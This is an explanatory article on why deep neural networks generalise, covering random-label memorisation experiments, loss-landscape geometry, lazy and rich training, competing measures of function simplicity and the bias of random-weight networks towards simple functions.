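# Simplicity bias, mode connectivity and grokking: three findings a theory of deep learning should explain

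## Trained networks, loss landscapes and the puzzle of generalisation

Simplicity bias, mode connectivity and grokking are three regularities that researchers have found in trained neural networks. All three bear on why networks generalise, meaning why a network that has fitted a limited set of examples also performs well on examples it was not trained on. Researchers still have no agreed theory of why this happens.

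### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a function, $f(x;\theta)$. The input $x$ might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a list of scores, one for each possible label. The weights $\theta$ are adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine which function the network computes. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, called the activation. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

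Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and aeroplanes. Researchers use 50,000 of them, the training set, to adjust a network's weights, and hold back the other 10,000 as a test set. Random guessing gets about 10% of the test labels right.

The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training set are from the correct ones. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. It starts from random weights, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

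$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of training examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about this process is hidden. Anyone who runs it can record every weight and gradient. But the results are too complicated to deduce directly from the rule. The rule also doesn't use the test set, so no step is designed to improve test performance.

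### Many weight settings fit the same data

The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights, which gives a height to every point in a space with one dimension per weight. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the smallest possible example. A network with two weights, $v$ and $w$, outputs $vwx$ for input $x$ and is trained to turn the input 1 into the output 1. The loss is $(vw-1)^2$, which is zero wherever $vw=1$. Those points form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

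Larger networks can fit their training data in far more ways. If the output is a single number, fitting each training example puts one equation on the weights, which normally removes one dimension of freedom. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves a version of this count for overparameterised networks, which have more weights than data points. With $n$ weights, $d$ data points, $n>d$ and smooth activations, the zero-loss settings generically form a smooth surface of $n-d$ dimensions. ("Generically" means possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. The surface could also be empty, but Cooper shows that it is not for a standard layered network with a suitable activation and at least $d$ neurons in its last hidden layer.) With $\ell$ outputs the dimension is $n-\ell d$. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 weights and ten outputs, there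 are 500,000 equations, which leaves over 1.1 million dimensions. Real image networks often use activations with a corner in them, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover, but the count still gives the right scale.

In the two-weight example, every zero-loss setting computes the same function, $f(x)=x$, but in general zero-loss settings can compute different functions. For example, suppose the linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ has one training example, with input $(1,1)$ and target 2. The weights $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(5,-3)$ all fit it perfectly, but on the new input $(1,0)$ they give 1, 2 and 5. Nothing in the training data favours one of these answers over another.

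### The random-label experiment

Classical statistical learning theory addressed this problem by restricting the class of functions the learner can produce. Its central results bound the gap between training and test error by a term that grows with the capacity of the class (roughly, how flexibly it can fit arbitrary data) and shrinks with the number of examples. If a class that is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data still fits the training data, the fit probably carries over to new data.

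Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether real networks are inflexible in this sense. They took CIFAR-10 and replaced every training label with one drawn at random from the ten classes. They drew the labels once and then kept them fixed. After that there is nothing to learn about the relation between picture and label, and a network can only fit the training set by memorising it. They then trained standard networks with the same SGD settings that they used for the true labels. These are the results, in per cent, without any of the usual aids against memorisation:

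| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

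With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. The networks also fitted images of random noise. When the experimenters corrupted only a fraction of the labels, test error rose steadily with that fraction, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels.

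Memorising was not even especially slow. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay written about ten years later, puts the slowdown on CIFAR-10 at a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the experiment with a different convolutional network, and their fitted curves imply about 12 passes through the full training set to reach 95% training accuracy on true labels, against about 36 on random ones. (They ran each configuration once, so the ratio is rough.)

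Why is this so damaging to the classical explanation? One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment. For a class $\mathcal{H}$ and data $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is

$$R = \underset{s_1,\dots,s_n}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}}\;\; \frac{s_1h(x_1)+s_2h(x_2)+\dots+s_nh(x_n)}{n}$$

where each $s_i$ is a random label, $+1$ or $-1$, and each function $h$ also answers $+1$ or $-1$. In words: draw random labels, find the function in the class that matches them best, and average the quality of the match over many draws. A class that can match any labelling scores 1, and the resulting bound on test error is then so loose that it excludes nothing. The VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, fails for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues backed this up with a construction.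 A two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. One projects the points onto a line so that they fall in some order, gives each point a neuron that switches on just before it, and solves for the output weights one after another.

The experiment also rules out the defence of the classical account that the full class is irrelevant because SGD may only reach a small and simple part of it, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable part were simple, training error and test error would have to stay close together, so the unavoidable 90% test error on random labels would come with high training error. Instead, training error was low because SGD found solutions that memorised the labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much swapping a single training example can change the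 outcome, doesn't help either, because in its standard form it is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels.

Both runs used the same architecture, size, optimiser and images. A quantity that depends only on these has the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference between 85.75% and 9.78%. The explanation must involve the labels or the particular weights that training produces.

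Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical results remain true, but that these networks do not meet their conditions. They add that the classical guarantees hold for the worst possible data distribution, so a very flexible model class may still do well on the data people actually have. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes its own title as "a bit of an exaggeration", and a commenter there objects that newer theories, such as those of very wide networks, rest on other notions of generalisation.

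### Equal fit, unequal generalisation

So the flexibility of the model class doesn't explain why trained networks generalise. A vast number of parameter settings fit the training data, and some of them generalise badly. The remaining puzzle is why training ends at one that generalises well.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that SGD can fit the true labels perfectly and still generalise poorly. They trained a network on randomly labelled copies of the training images, then trained it from the resulting weights on the true labels. For ResNet18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, plain SGD reached 100% training accuracy from both this bad start and the usual random one, but test accuracy was 56.0% from the bad start and 84.8% from the random one. From the bad start, SGD stopped at the nearest perfect fit, moving the weights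 a distance of only about 0.2 times their overall size, compared with about 0.95 from the random start.

Weight decay changes this. It is a training rule that shrinks all weights a little at every step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. For plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so of two settings that fit equally well, it favours the one with smaller weights. Simon and colleagues note that in the limit of very weak decay and very long training, training first minimises the loss and only then shrinks the weights, at constant loss. With weight decay, training from Liu and colleagues' bad start reached 83.2% test accuracy, up from 56.0% without it. Adding data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies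 of the images) raised this to 94.2%, within half a percentage point of the result from the random start under the same treatment.

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that weight decay does not solve the puzzle of generalisation. From an ordinary random start, their small Inception network reached 89.05% test accuracy with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, where accuracy was 77.84% with the full set of regularisers and 59.80% with none, but guessing would give only 0.1%. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorisation. The ImageNet network still fitted 87.81% of random labels with it on, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them. Most of the preference for solutions that generalise must therefore come from the ordinary random start and plain SGD.

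The linear case shows how they do it. In the example with one training input $(1,1)$, every gradient is a multiple of that input, so gradient descent from $(0,0)$ can only move along the line through $(1,1)$. It ends at $(1,1)$, the smallest weights that fit. Zhang and colleagues derived the same result for linear models of any size that start from zero. But they found that small weights are a poor guide to generalisation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of the smallest weights that fit from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%.

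The experiment of Attri and Guth adds a useful fact about what gets selected. They trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. With true labels the 20 networks largely agreed with one another on test images. With random labels they all came to agree on the training images, as they had to, while on test images each grew more confident and they disagreed more and more. So when the labels have structure, training from different starts leads to roughly the same function; when they don't, the start has a large say. (Some agreement did survive on natural images with random labels, more than on random pixels, so the images themselves still leave a trace.)

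*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network's inner layers end up with low rank after training on true labels, meaning that their weight matrices act along few independent directions, and with much higher rank after training on random labels. But networks that memorise can still retain useful information. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained simple classifiers on the hidden layers of networks that had memorised corrupted labels, and found that these classifiers could generalise better than the network's own output. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) starts from this result.

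### Initialisation scale, and lazy and rich training

The initialisation scale, which is the typical size of the random starting weights, also matters because it helps determine whether a network's internal features change during training or stay nearly the same.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, isolated the effect with a single knob. Subtract the network's initial output, multiply what is left by a number $\alpha$, and train the result:

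$$F(x;\theta) = \alpha\,[f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0)]$$

If $\alpha$ is large, the weights need to move only a distance of order $1/\alpha$ to change the output by a given amount. Over that distance the network is almost exactly linear in its weights, because the curvature contributes only about $\alpha\times(1/\alpha)^2 = 1/\alpha$ to the output. The network therefore behaves like a linear model on the features it had at random initialisation, which is called lazy training. If $\alpha$ is small, the weights have to move far and the features change substantially, which is called rich training.

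Simon and colleagues reproduce the standard illustration of rich and lazy training, in which a network of 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" network with three. With $\alpha=0.1$, training is rich: the neurons' weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's directions. With $\alpha=30$, training is lazy: they hardly move, although the loss still falls.

A larger initialisation acts much like a larger multiplier. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no constant terms, multiplying all starting weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Rich training therefore tends to appear at small initialisation scales, as *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that the relative size of the weights in different layers can also move a network between lazy and rich, even when all the weights start small. Under standard initialisation, training gets lazier as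 layers get wider, unless the final layer's weights are shrunk faster than usual.

Rich training does not always generalise better than lazy training. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, another convolutional network, in both regimes on CIFAR-10, and got 89.7% test accuracy with standard training and 61.7% with lazy training. But the lazy network reached only 61.0% on its training set, so its low test accuracy reflects a failure to fit the data rather than a failure to generalise. For fully connected networks on real data, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) found that lazy training tends to do better.

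### Three findings about selection

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions out of the many that fit the training data. It can come from the architecture, which may make simple functions easier to find, or from the training process.

Mode connectivity concerns how the solutions are arranged. A mode is a low-loss setting of the weights that one training run reaches, and two modes from separate runs can often be joined by a continuous path of low-loss settings. Cooper's dimension count doesn't settle whether such paths exist. In the two-weight example, the solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ lie on separate curves, and any path between them crosses a point where $vw=0$ and the loss is 1. Spare neurons can remove such obstacles. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that when a network is wider than the smallest one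 that solves the task, the zero-loss settings that come from expanding a smallest solution form a single connected set.

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data until much later in training, when its test performance rises. The training loss can be close to zero for most of that time, so a low training loss alone does not show whether the network has reached a solution that generalises. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes that the network first fits the data lazily and learns useful features only later.

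## What makes one function simpler than another

Researchers who claim that networks prefer simple functions measure simplicity in several ways, and the same function can be simple by one measure and complex by another. Some measures apply to the function itself, some to a list of its outputs, and some to the weights of a network that computes it. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful measure should work for any task and architecture, be computable for a large trained network, and be something that training can optimise directly. They argue that most existing measures meet only some of these requirements.

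The measures are easiest to compare on Boolean functions, which take a string of $n$ bits and return one bit. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses $n=7$ for its smallest networks, which gives 128 possible inputs. Listing the output for each input gives a truth table of 128 bits, so there are $2^{128}$ functions. Four of them make good test cases: the constant function, which always returns 0; the single-bit function, which returns one chosen bit; majority, which returns 1 if at least four of the seven bits are 1; and parity, which returns 1 if the number of ones is odd.

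### Short programs and short codes

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. For a Boolean function, the object is usually the truth table. All four test cases have short programs. For parity, the program adds up the bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two. Most tables have no short program. There are fewer than $2^{118}$ programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one table in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than a list of the 128 outputs.

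No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program that is still running, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Researchers therefore use compression as a stand-in. Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity cuts a string from left to right into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred before. A string with many repeats has few words. The version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, for a string $x$ of length $N$, is

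$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2(N)\,\frac{\text{words}(x) + \text{words}(x\text{ reversed})}{2}$$

with the value $\log_2(N)$ for a string of all zeros or all ones. For example, the 128-bit string 0101...01 splits into 0, then 1, then one long repeat. That makes three words in either direction, and a score of $7\times 3 = 21$.

A low LZ score means that a function has a short description, but a function with a high score may have one too. Valle Pérez and colleagues give the example of the digits of $\pi$, which a short program can print but LZ compression barely shortens. Entropy is a cruder measure. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) defines it as $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs with output 1. It depends only on how many ones the table contains, so 0101...01 gets the same maximal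 score as a random table that is half ones.

Description length extends the idea to data. In the two-part code that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use, one first encodes a model $p$ and then uses the model to encode the labels $y$ of the inputs $x$:

$$\text{total bits} = L(p) + \sum_{(x,y)} -\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

Encoding a label takes one bit if the model gave it probability ½, and no bits if the model gave it probability 1. Suppose one model takes 1,000 more bits to describe than another but needs 0.2 fewer bits for each label. It gives the shorter total only if there are more than 5,000 examples. So the best choice depends on the amount of data, even though the length of each model's description is fixed.

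### Sensitivity, frequency and degree

Other measures track how fast the output changes as the input changes. The sensitivity of a Boolean function at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped alone. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) mostly uses the average sensitivity over all inputs, divided by the number of input bits, $n$. Flipping any bit changes the output of parity, so its sensitivity is $n$ at every input. A function that depends on only $k$ bits has a sensitivity of at most $k$.

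For inputs that are real numbers, the corresponding idea is frequency. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, write the result as a sum of waves, and take the average frequency:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}} = \frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$. Replacing the waves with polynomials of increasing order gives a measure of polynomial order.

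Boolean functions also have a Fourier expansion, which ties these notions together. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 0 or 1. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows that every function is then a weighted sum of products of distinct bits, in exactly one way. For the majority of three bits,

$$\text{maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3) - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

The degree is the number of bits in the longest product that appears, here three. Parity is the single product $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, so its degree is $n$. If the outputs are also $\pm1$, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and one can treat each square as a share of the function. The majority of three has ¾ of its weight on single bits and ¼ on the triple product. (O'Donnell's lecture notes give ½ and ½, which must be a slip, since each of the four squared coefficients is ¼.)

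Flipping bit $i$ reverses the sign of exactly those products that contain it. Working this through gives

$$\text{average sensitivity} = \sum_S |S|\,c_S^2$$

where $c_S$ is the coefficient of the product of the bits in $S$, and $|S|$ is the number of those bits. So average sensitivity is the average length of the products, while degree is the length of the longest one, however small its coefficient.

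This makes degree an unreliable measure for real networks, because a negligible high-order term can determine it. Zhang, Li and colleagues replace it with an "effective degree". They fit the network's output along the straight line between two data points with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that keeps such fits stable, and add up the degrees of the terms, weighted by the absolute size of their coefficients. Then they average over many pairs of points. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) instead defines complexity through the relative size of the highest-order derivative. This definition requires a highest-order derivative that isn't zero, which a network with smooth activations such as tanh generally doesn't have.

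### Linear pieces, norm and rank

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, so one can measure the complexity of its function by counting the regions. Zhang, Li and colleagues object that the count depends on the architecture and is hard to estimate for large networks. A barely visible bend also adds as much to the count as a sharp corner.

Norm and rank are properties of the weights, not of the function they compute. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 changes the norm but not the function. Adding neurons whose outputs are multiplied by zero can also raise the rank without changing the function. To get a property of the function, one has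 to take the smallest norm or rank among all the weight settings that compute it, and this minimum still depends on the architecture.

### Parity is both simple and complex

These are the values for the four test functions with $n=7$, worked out from the definitions:

| Measure | Applies to | Constant | Single bit | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Truth table | Short program | Short program | Short program | Short program |
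| LZ complexity | Truth table, inputs in numerical order | 7 | 21 or 28 | 70 | 91 |
| Entropy | Truth table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms in the shortest OR of ANDs | Formula for the function | 0 | 1 | 35 | 64 |
| Average sensitivity | Function | 0 | 1 | 2.19 | 7 |
| Fourier degree | Function | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Degree in arithmetic modulo 2 | Function | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Linear pieces | A piecewise-linear fit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
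| Smallest norm for one threshold neuron | Weights | 0 | 1 | 2.65 | Impossible |

(The linear pieces for majority and parity come from plotting the output against the number of ones and joining the dots. The norm is for a neuron with $\pm1$ inputs whose weighted sum must be at least 1 in size, leaving out its constant term.)

Parity is about as simple as a function gets when measured by program length, but as complex as possible when measured by average sensitivity. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) explains that parity is hard to approximate because no combination of terms that each use fewer than all $n$ bits does better than chance. Someone who knows six of the seven bits still has no information about the answer. If networks prefer functions with short programs, they should find parity easy, whereas if they prefer functions with low sensitivity,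 they should find it very hard. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, generalised poorly on parity, which favours sensitivity as the relevant measure.

Majority has the same Fourier degree as parity, but 68% of its Fourier weight is on single bits and only about 10% is on the seven-bit product, so average sensitivity distinguishes the two functions and degree doesn't. Valle Pérez and colleagues use another measure, the critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs for which flipping some single bit changes the output. It equals 1 for parity, but also for the single-bit function, since flipping the chosen bit always changes the output.

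The LZ score of parity depends partly on the order in which the inputs are listed. If each input differs from the one before it by a single bit (an ordering known as a Gray code), the truth table of parity becomes 0101...01 and its score falls from 91 to 21. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect of the ordering negligible if the ordering is simple. That is reasonable for Kolmogorov complexity, because reordering the inputs adds little to the length of a program, but it does not hold for the LZ score of parity.

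The measures disagree less on most functions that networks produce. Valle Pérez and colleagues and Teney and colleagues each found that their measures correlate across networks with random weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that a function with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high sensitivity, as parity does.

### The choice of language

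Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c$$

because one can write an interpreter for $B$ in $A$, and $c$ is the length of that interpreter. For a very long object, $c$ hardly matters. But a truth table of 128 bits is shorter than almost any interpreter. One could pick a random-looking table and design a language in which a one-bit program prints it, and in that language this table would be among the simplest. So there is no language-independent fact about whether parity is simpler than majority on seven bits. What does survive is the behaviour as $n$ grows. In any language, the programs for all four test functions grow only about as fast as the number of digits in $n$, while a typical table needs about $2^n$ bits.

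Mingard and colleagues also point out a gap between theory and experiment. A theorem limits how often random weights can produce a function of high complexity, but it holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. The experiments test small systems and use computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. The bound still works well there, but nobody fully understands why.

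Formulas show the same dependence on a smaller scale. Written as an OR of ANDs, with NOT allowed on the inputs, parity needs 64 terms and majority needs 35. If exclusive-or is also allowed, parity needs only six operations, fewer than majority. O'Donnell gives an algebraic version, in which parity has degree 1 because it is the sum of the bits in arithmetic where $1+1=0$.

For a neural network, the architecture serves as the language. A single neuron with a cosine activation computes parity exactly, because $\cos(\pi(x_1+\dots+x_7))$ is $+1$ when the number of ones is even and $-1$ when it is odd. A single ReLU neuron can't do this. Marty and colleagues therefore define a model's complexity relative to the learner, whose basic operations may already encode information about the task.

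### Simplicity bias and the ideas confused with it

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones, whereas simplicity bias concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training. Teney and colleagues distinguish the two because an architecture can favour low-frequency functions before any training. A network with spectral bias can still learn a complicated function if it trains for long enough on data that require one, such as data with random labels. A preference for short programs also wouldn't imply spectral bias, since parity has a short program but the highest possible frequency.

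Low-rank bias, the tendency of training to end at weight matrices of low rank, doesn't imply low frequency either. Seven ReLU neurons can compute the parity of seven bits if they all add up the same bits but have different thresholds, and their weight matrix has rank 1. Conversely, a linear layer that copies seven bits to seven outputs has rank 7, although each output depends on only one bit.

A flat minimum is a low-loss point around which the loss rises slowly in every direction. Flatness depends on the weights as well as on the function. In the two-weight network with output $vwx$ and loss $(vw-1)^2$, the solutions $(v,w)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function. But the total curvature of the loss, which is $2(v^2+w^2)$ at a solution, is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Flatness also doesn't guarantee simplicity. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification,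 scaling up the last layer of any network that fits its training labels drives the curvature towards zero, even if the network has only memorised the labels.

Flatness and simplicity may still tend to go together. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that simple functions fill much larger regions of weight space and are therefore likely to have flat minima, though sharp settings of the weights may produce the same functions. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, uses both flatness and compressibility to measure a function's complexity. In a particle-physics task, a penalty that encouraged the network to respect a physical symmetry cut the total curvature to 12% of its value without the penalty and made the network easier for a smaller one to imitate. But the experiment compared only one network of each kind, so it can't show that one property implies the other.

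Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature that predicts the labels in the training data but fails elsewhere. A network that learns to tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water has learned a shortcut. Simplicity bias can cause this when the background is easier to use than the bird, but whether a feature is a shortcut depends on where people later use the network, even if the function is the same. Unreliable features can also be complex. Marty and colleagues built a task in which the label depends on the shape of a handwritten digit, but a collection of small watermarks also helps predict it in the training data. To use the watermarks, a network has to memorise them one by one, so their theory predicts that simplicity bias will keep it from relying on them until it has enough data to make memorising them worthwhile.

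## Networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions

To test whether a preference for simple functions comes from the architecture or from training, researchers can study untrained networks. They draw a network's weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this millions of times. If simple functions turn up far more often than complex ones, the preference exists before training.

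### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on functions of seven bits. Their starting point is the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the weights, $\theta$, to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Random weights therefore give each function a probability:

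$$P(f) = \text{probability that } f_\theta = f \text{ when } \theta \text{ is random}$$

The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each, one binary output and about 2,000 weights. It can compute almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions of seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew $10^{10}$ weight settings from one distribution and $10^7$ from each of several others, some Gaussian and some uniform. They wrote out the truth table for each draw and counted how often each table occurred.

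If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The frequencies covered the whole range that a sample of this size can reveal, and the choice of distribution hardly changed the curve. The $r$-th most frequent function had a probability close to

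$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

By this formula, the most frequent function accounts for about 1% of draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the formula to all $2^{128}$ functions and estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can't measure a probability much below $10^{-10}$, so the sample covers about eight of those orders and the rest is extrapolation.

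They then plotted frequency against LZ complexity, using $10^8$ draws. They left out functions that occurred only once, since a single occurrence gives an estimate of $10^{-8}$ even if the true probability is far lower. Every frequent function had low complexity. The pattern was similar when they measured complexity by the size of the smallest Boolean expression or by sensitivity to flipped bits. They also found it in a four-layer convolutional network. In that case, a "function" was a labelling of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they approximated its probability.

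### Why frequent functions have to be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the LZ score, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function.

The bound rests on a coding argument. Suppose a program contains a description of the network. It can run through all the weight settings (rounded to finitely many), work out the probability of every function, and assign each function a codeword, with the shortest codewords going to the most probable functions. Standard coding theory gives a function with probability $P(f)$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The program plus the codeword is then enough to print $f$, so

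$$K(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + C$$

where $C$ is mostly the length of the description of the network. Rearranging gives $P(f)\le 2^{-K(f)+C}$. A function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs only about ten bits beyond $C$, so it can't be complex.

Nothing in this argument is special to neural networks. The same bound fits the map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into, and a map from financial mathematics that prices options. Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions that a map should meet:

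- Its own description must be short compared with a typical output. Otherwise $C$ swamps everything.
- It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can collect more inputs than others.
- The number of outputs must be large.
- The map must be nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias.
- It must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of $\pi$, which a compressor wrongly scores as complex.

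They consider the last condition the least understood. The first holds when the number of input bits $n$ is large, because the description of a network grows roughly with $\log n$, while a typical truth table needs $2^n$ bits. In the seven-bit experiment the table has only 128 bits and the condition fails, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good fit found there.

In their 2019 paper on low-entropy functions, Mingard and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't even explain why networks are biased. It only implies that any bias favours simple functions. A map that gave every function the same probability, $2^{-128}$, would still satisfy the bound. The bound also depends only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures.

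To show that a bias exists, they studied the perceptron, a single neuron that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that if the distribution of the weights is symmetric around zero in each coordinate and there is no constant term, then the number $t$ of the $2^n$ possible inputs that give output 1 is equally likely to be any of $0, 1, \dots, 2^n-1$. They did this by drawing the sizes of the weights first and their signs second. With $n=2$ and weights of size 3 and 1, for example, the four choices of sign $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$ give $t=3$, 2, 1 and 0. Each value of $t$ occurs exactly once, and the same happens for any sizes and any $n$.

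With seven inputs, each value of $t$ therefore has probability 1/128. Only one function has $t=0$, the constant 0, so its probability is 1/128, compared with $2^{-128}$ if all functions were equally likely. Seven functions share the 1/128 for $t=1$, and a much larger number share it for each value near 64. This proves a bias towards functions with low entropy, though only for a perceptron, which can't compute most functions. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias towards low entropy.

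### Does gradient descent find the same functions?

These results bear on trained networks only if training picks functions in roughly the same proportions as random draws do. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities. The first is the probability that SGD, from a random start, ends at the function $f$ once it has fitted the training set $S$. The second is the probability of getting $f$ by drawing weights at random and throwing away every draw that doesn't fit $S$:

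$$P_B(f\mid S) = \begin{cases} P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit. The training data only remove functions here. If one surviving function was a million times more likely than another before, it still is.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its answers on 100 test images, which still leaves $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$. They trained the network a million times and recorded its answers as soon as it reached 100% training accuracy. They compared these answers with those of random networks that fit the same training data. Almost no random draw of weights would fit 10,000 images, so they used a Gaussian process,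 the joint Gaussian distribution that the outputs of a very wide random network follow. They conditioned it on the training labels and sampled from it directly.

They also repeated the comparison after randomising 20% of the training labels, with 50 test images:

| | True labels | 20% random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, random sampling | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Average test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
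| Share of sampled functions that SGD also found | 99.96% | 99.3% |
| Share of SGD's functions that sampling also found | 97.70% | 24.3% |

(The shares count each function by how often it occurred.)

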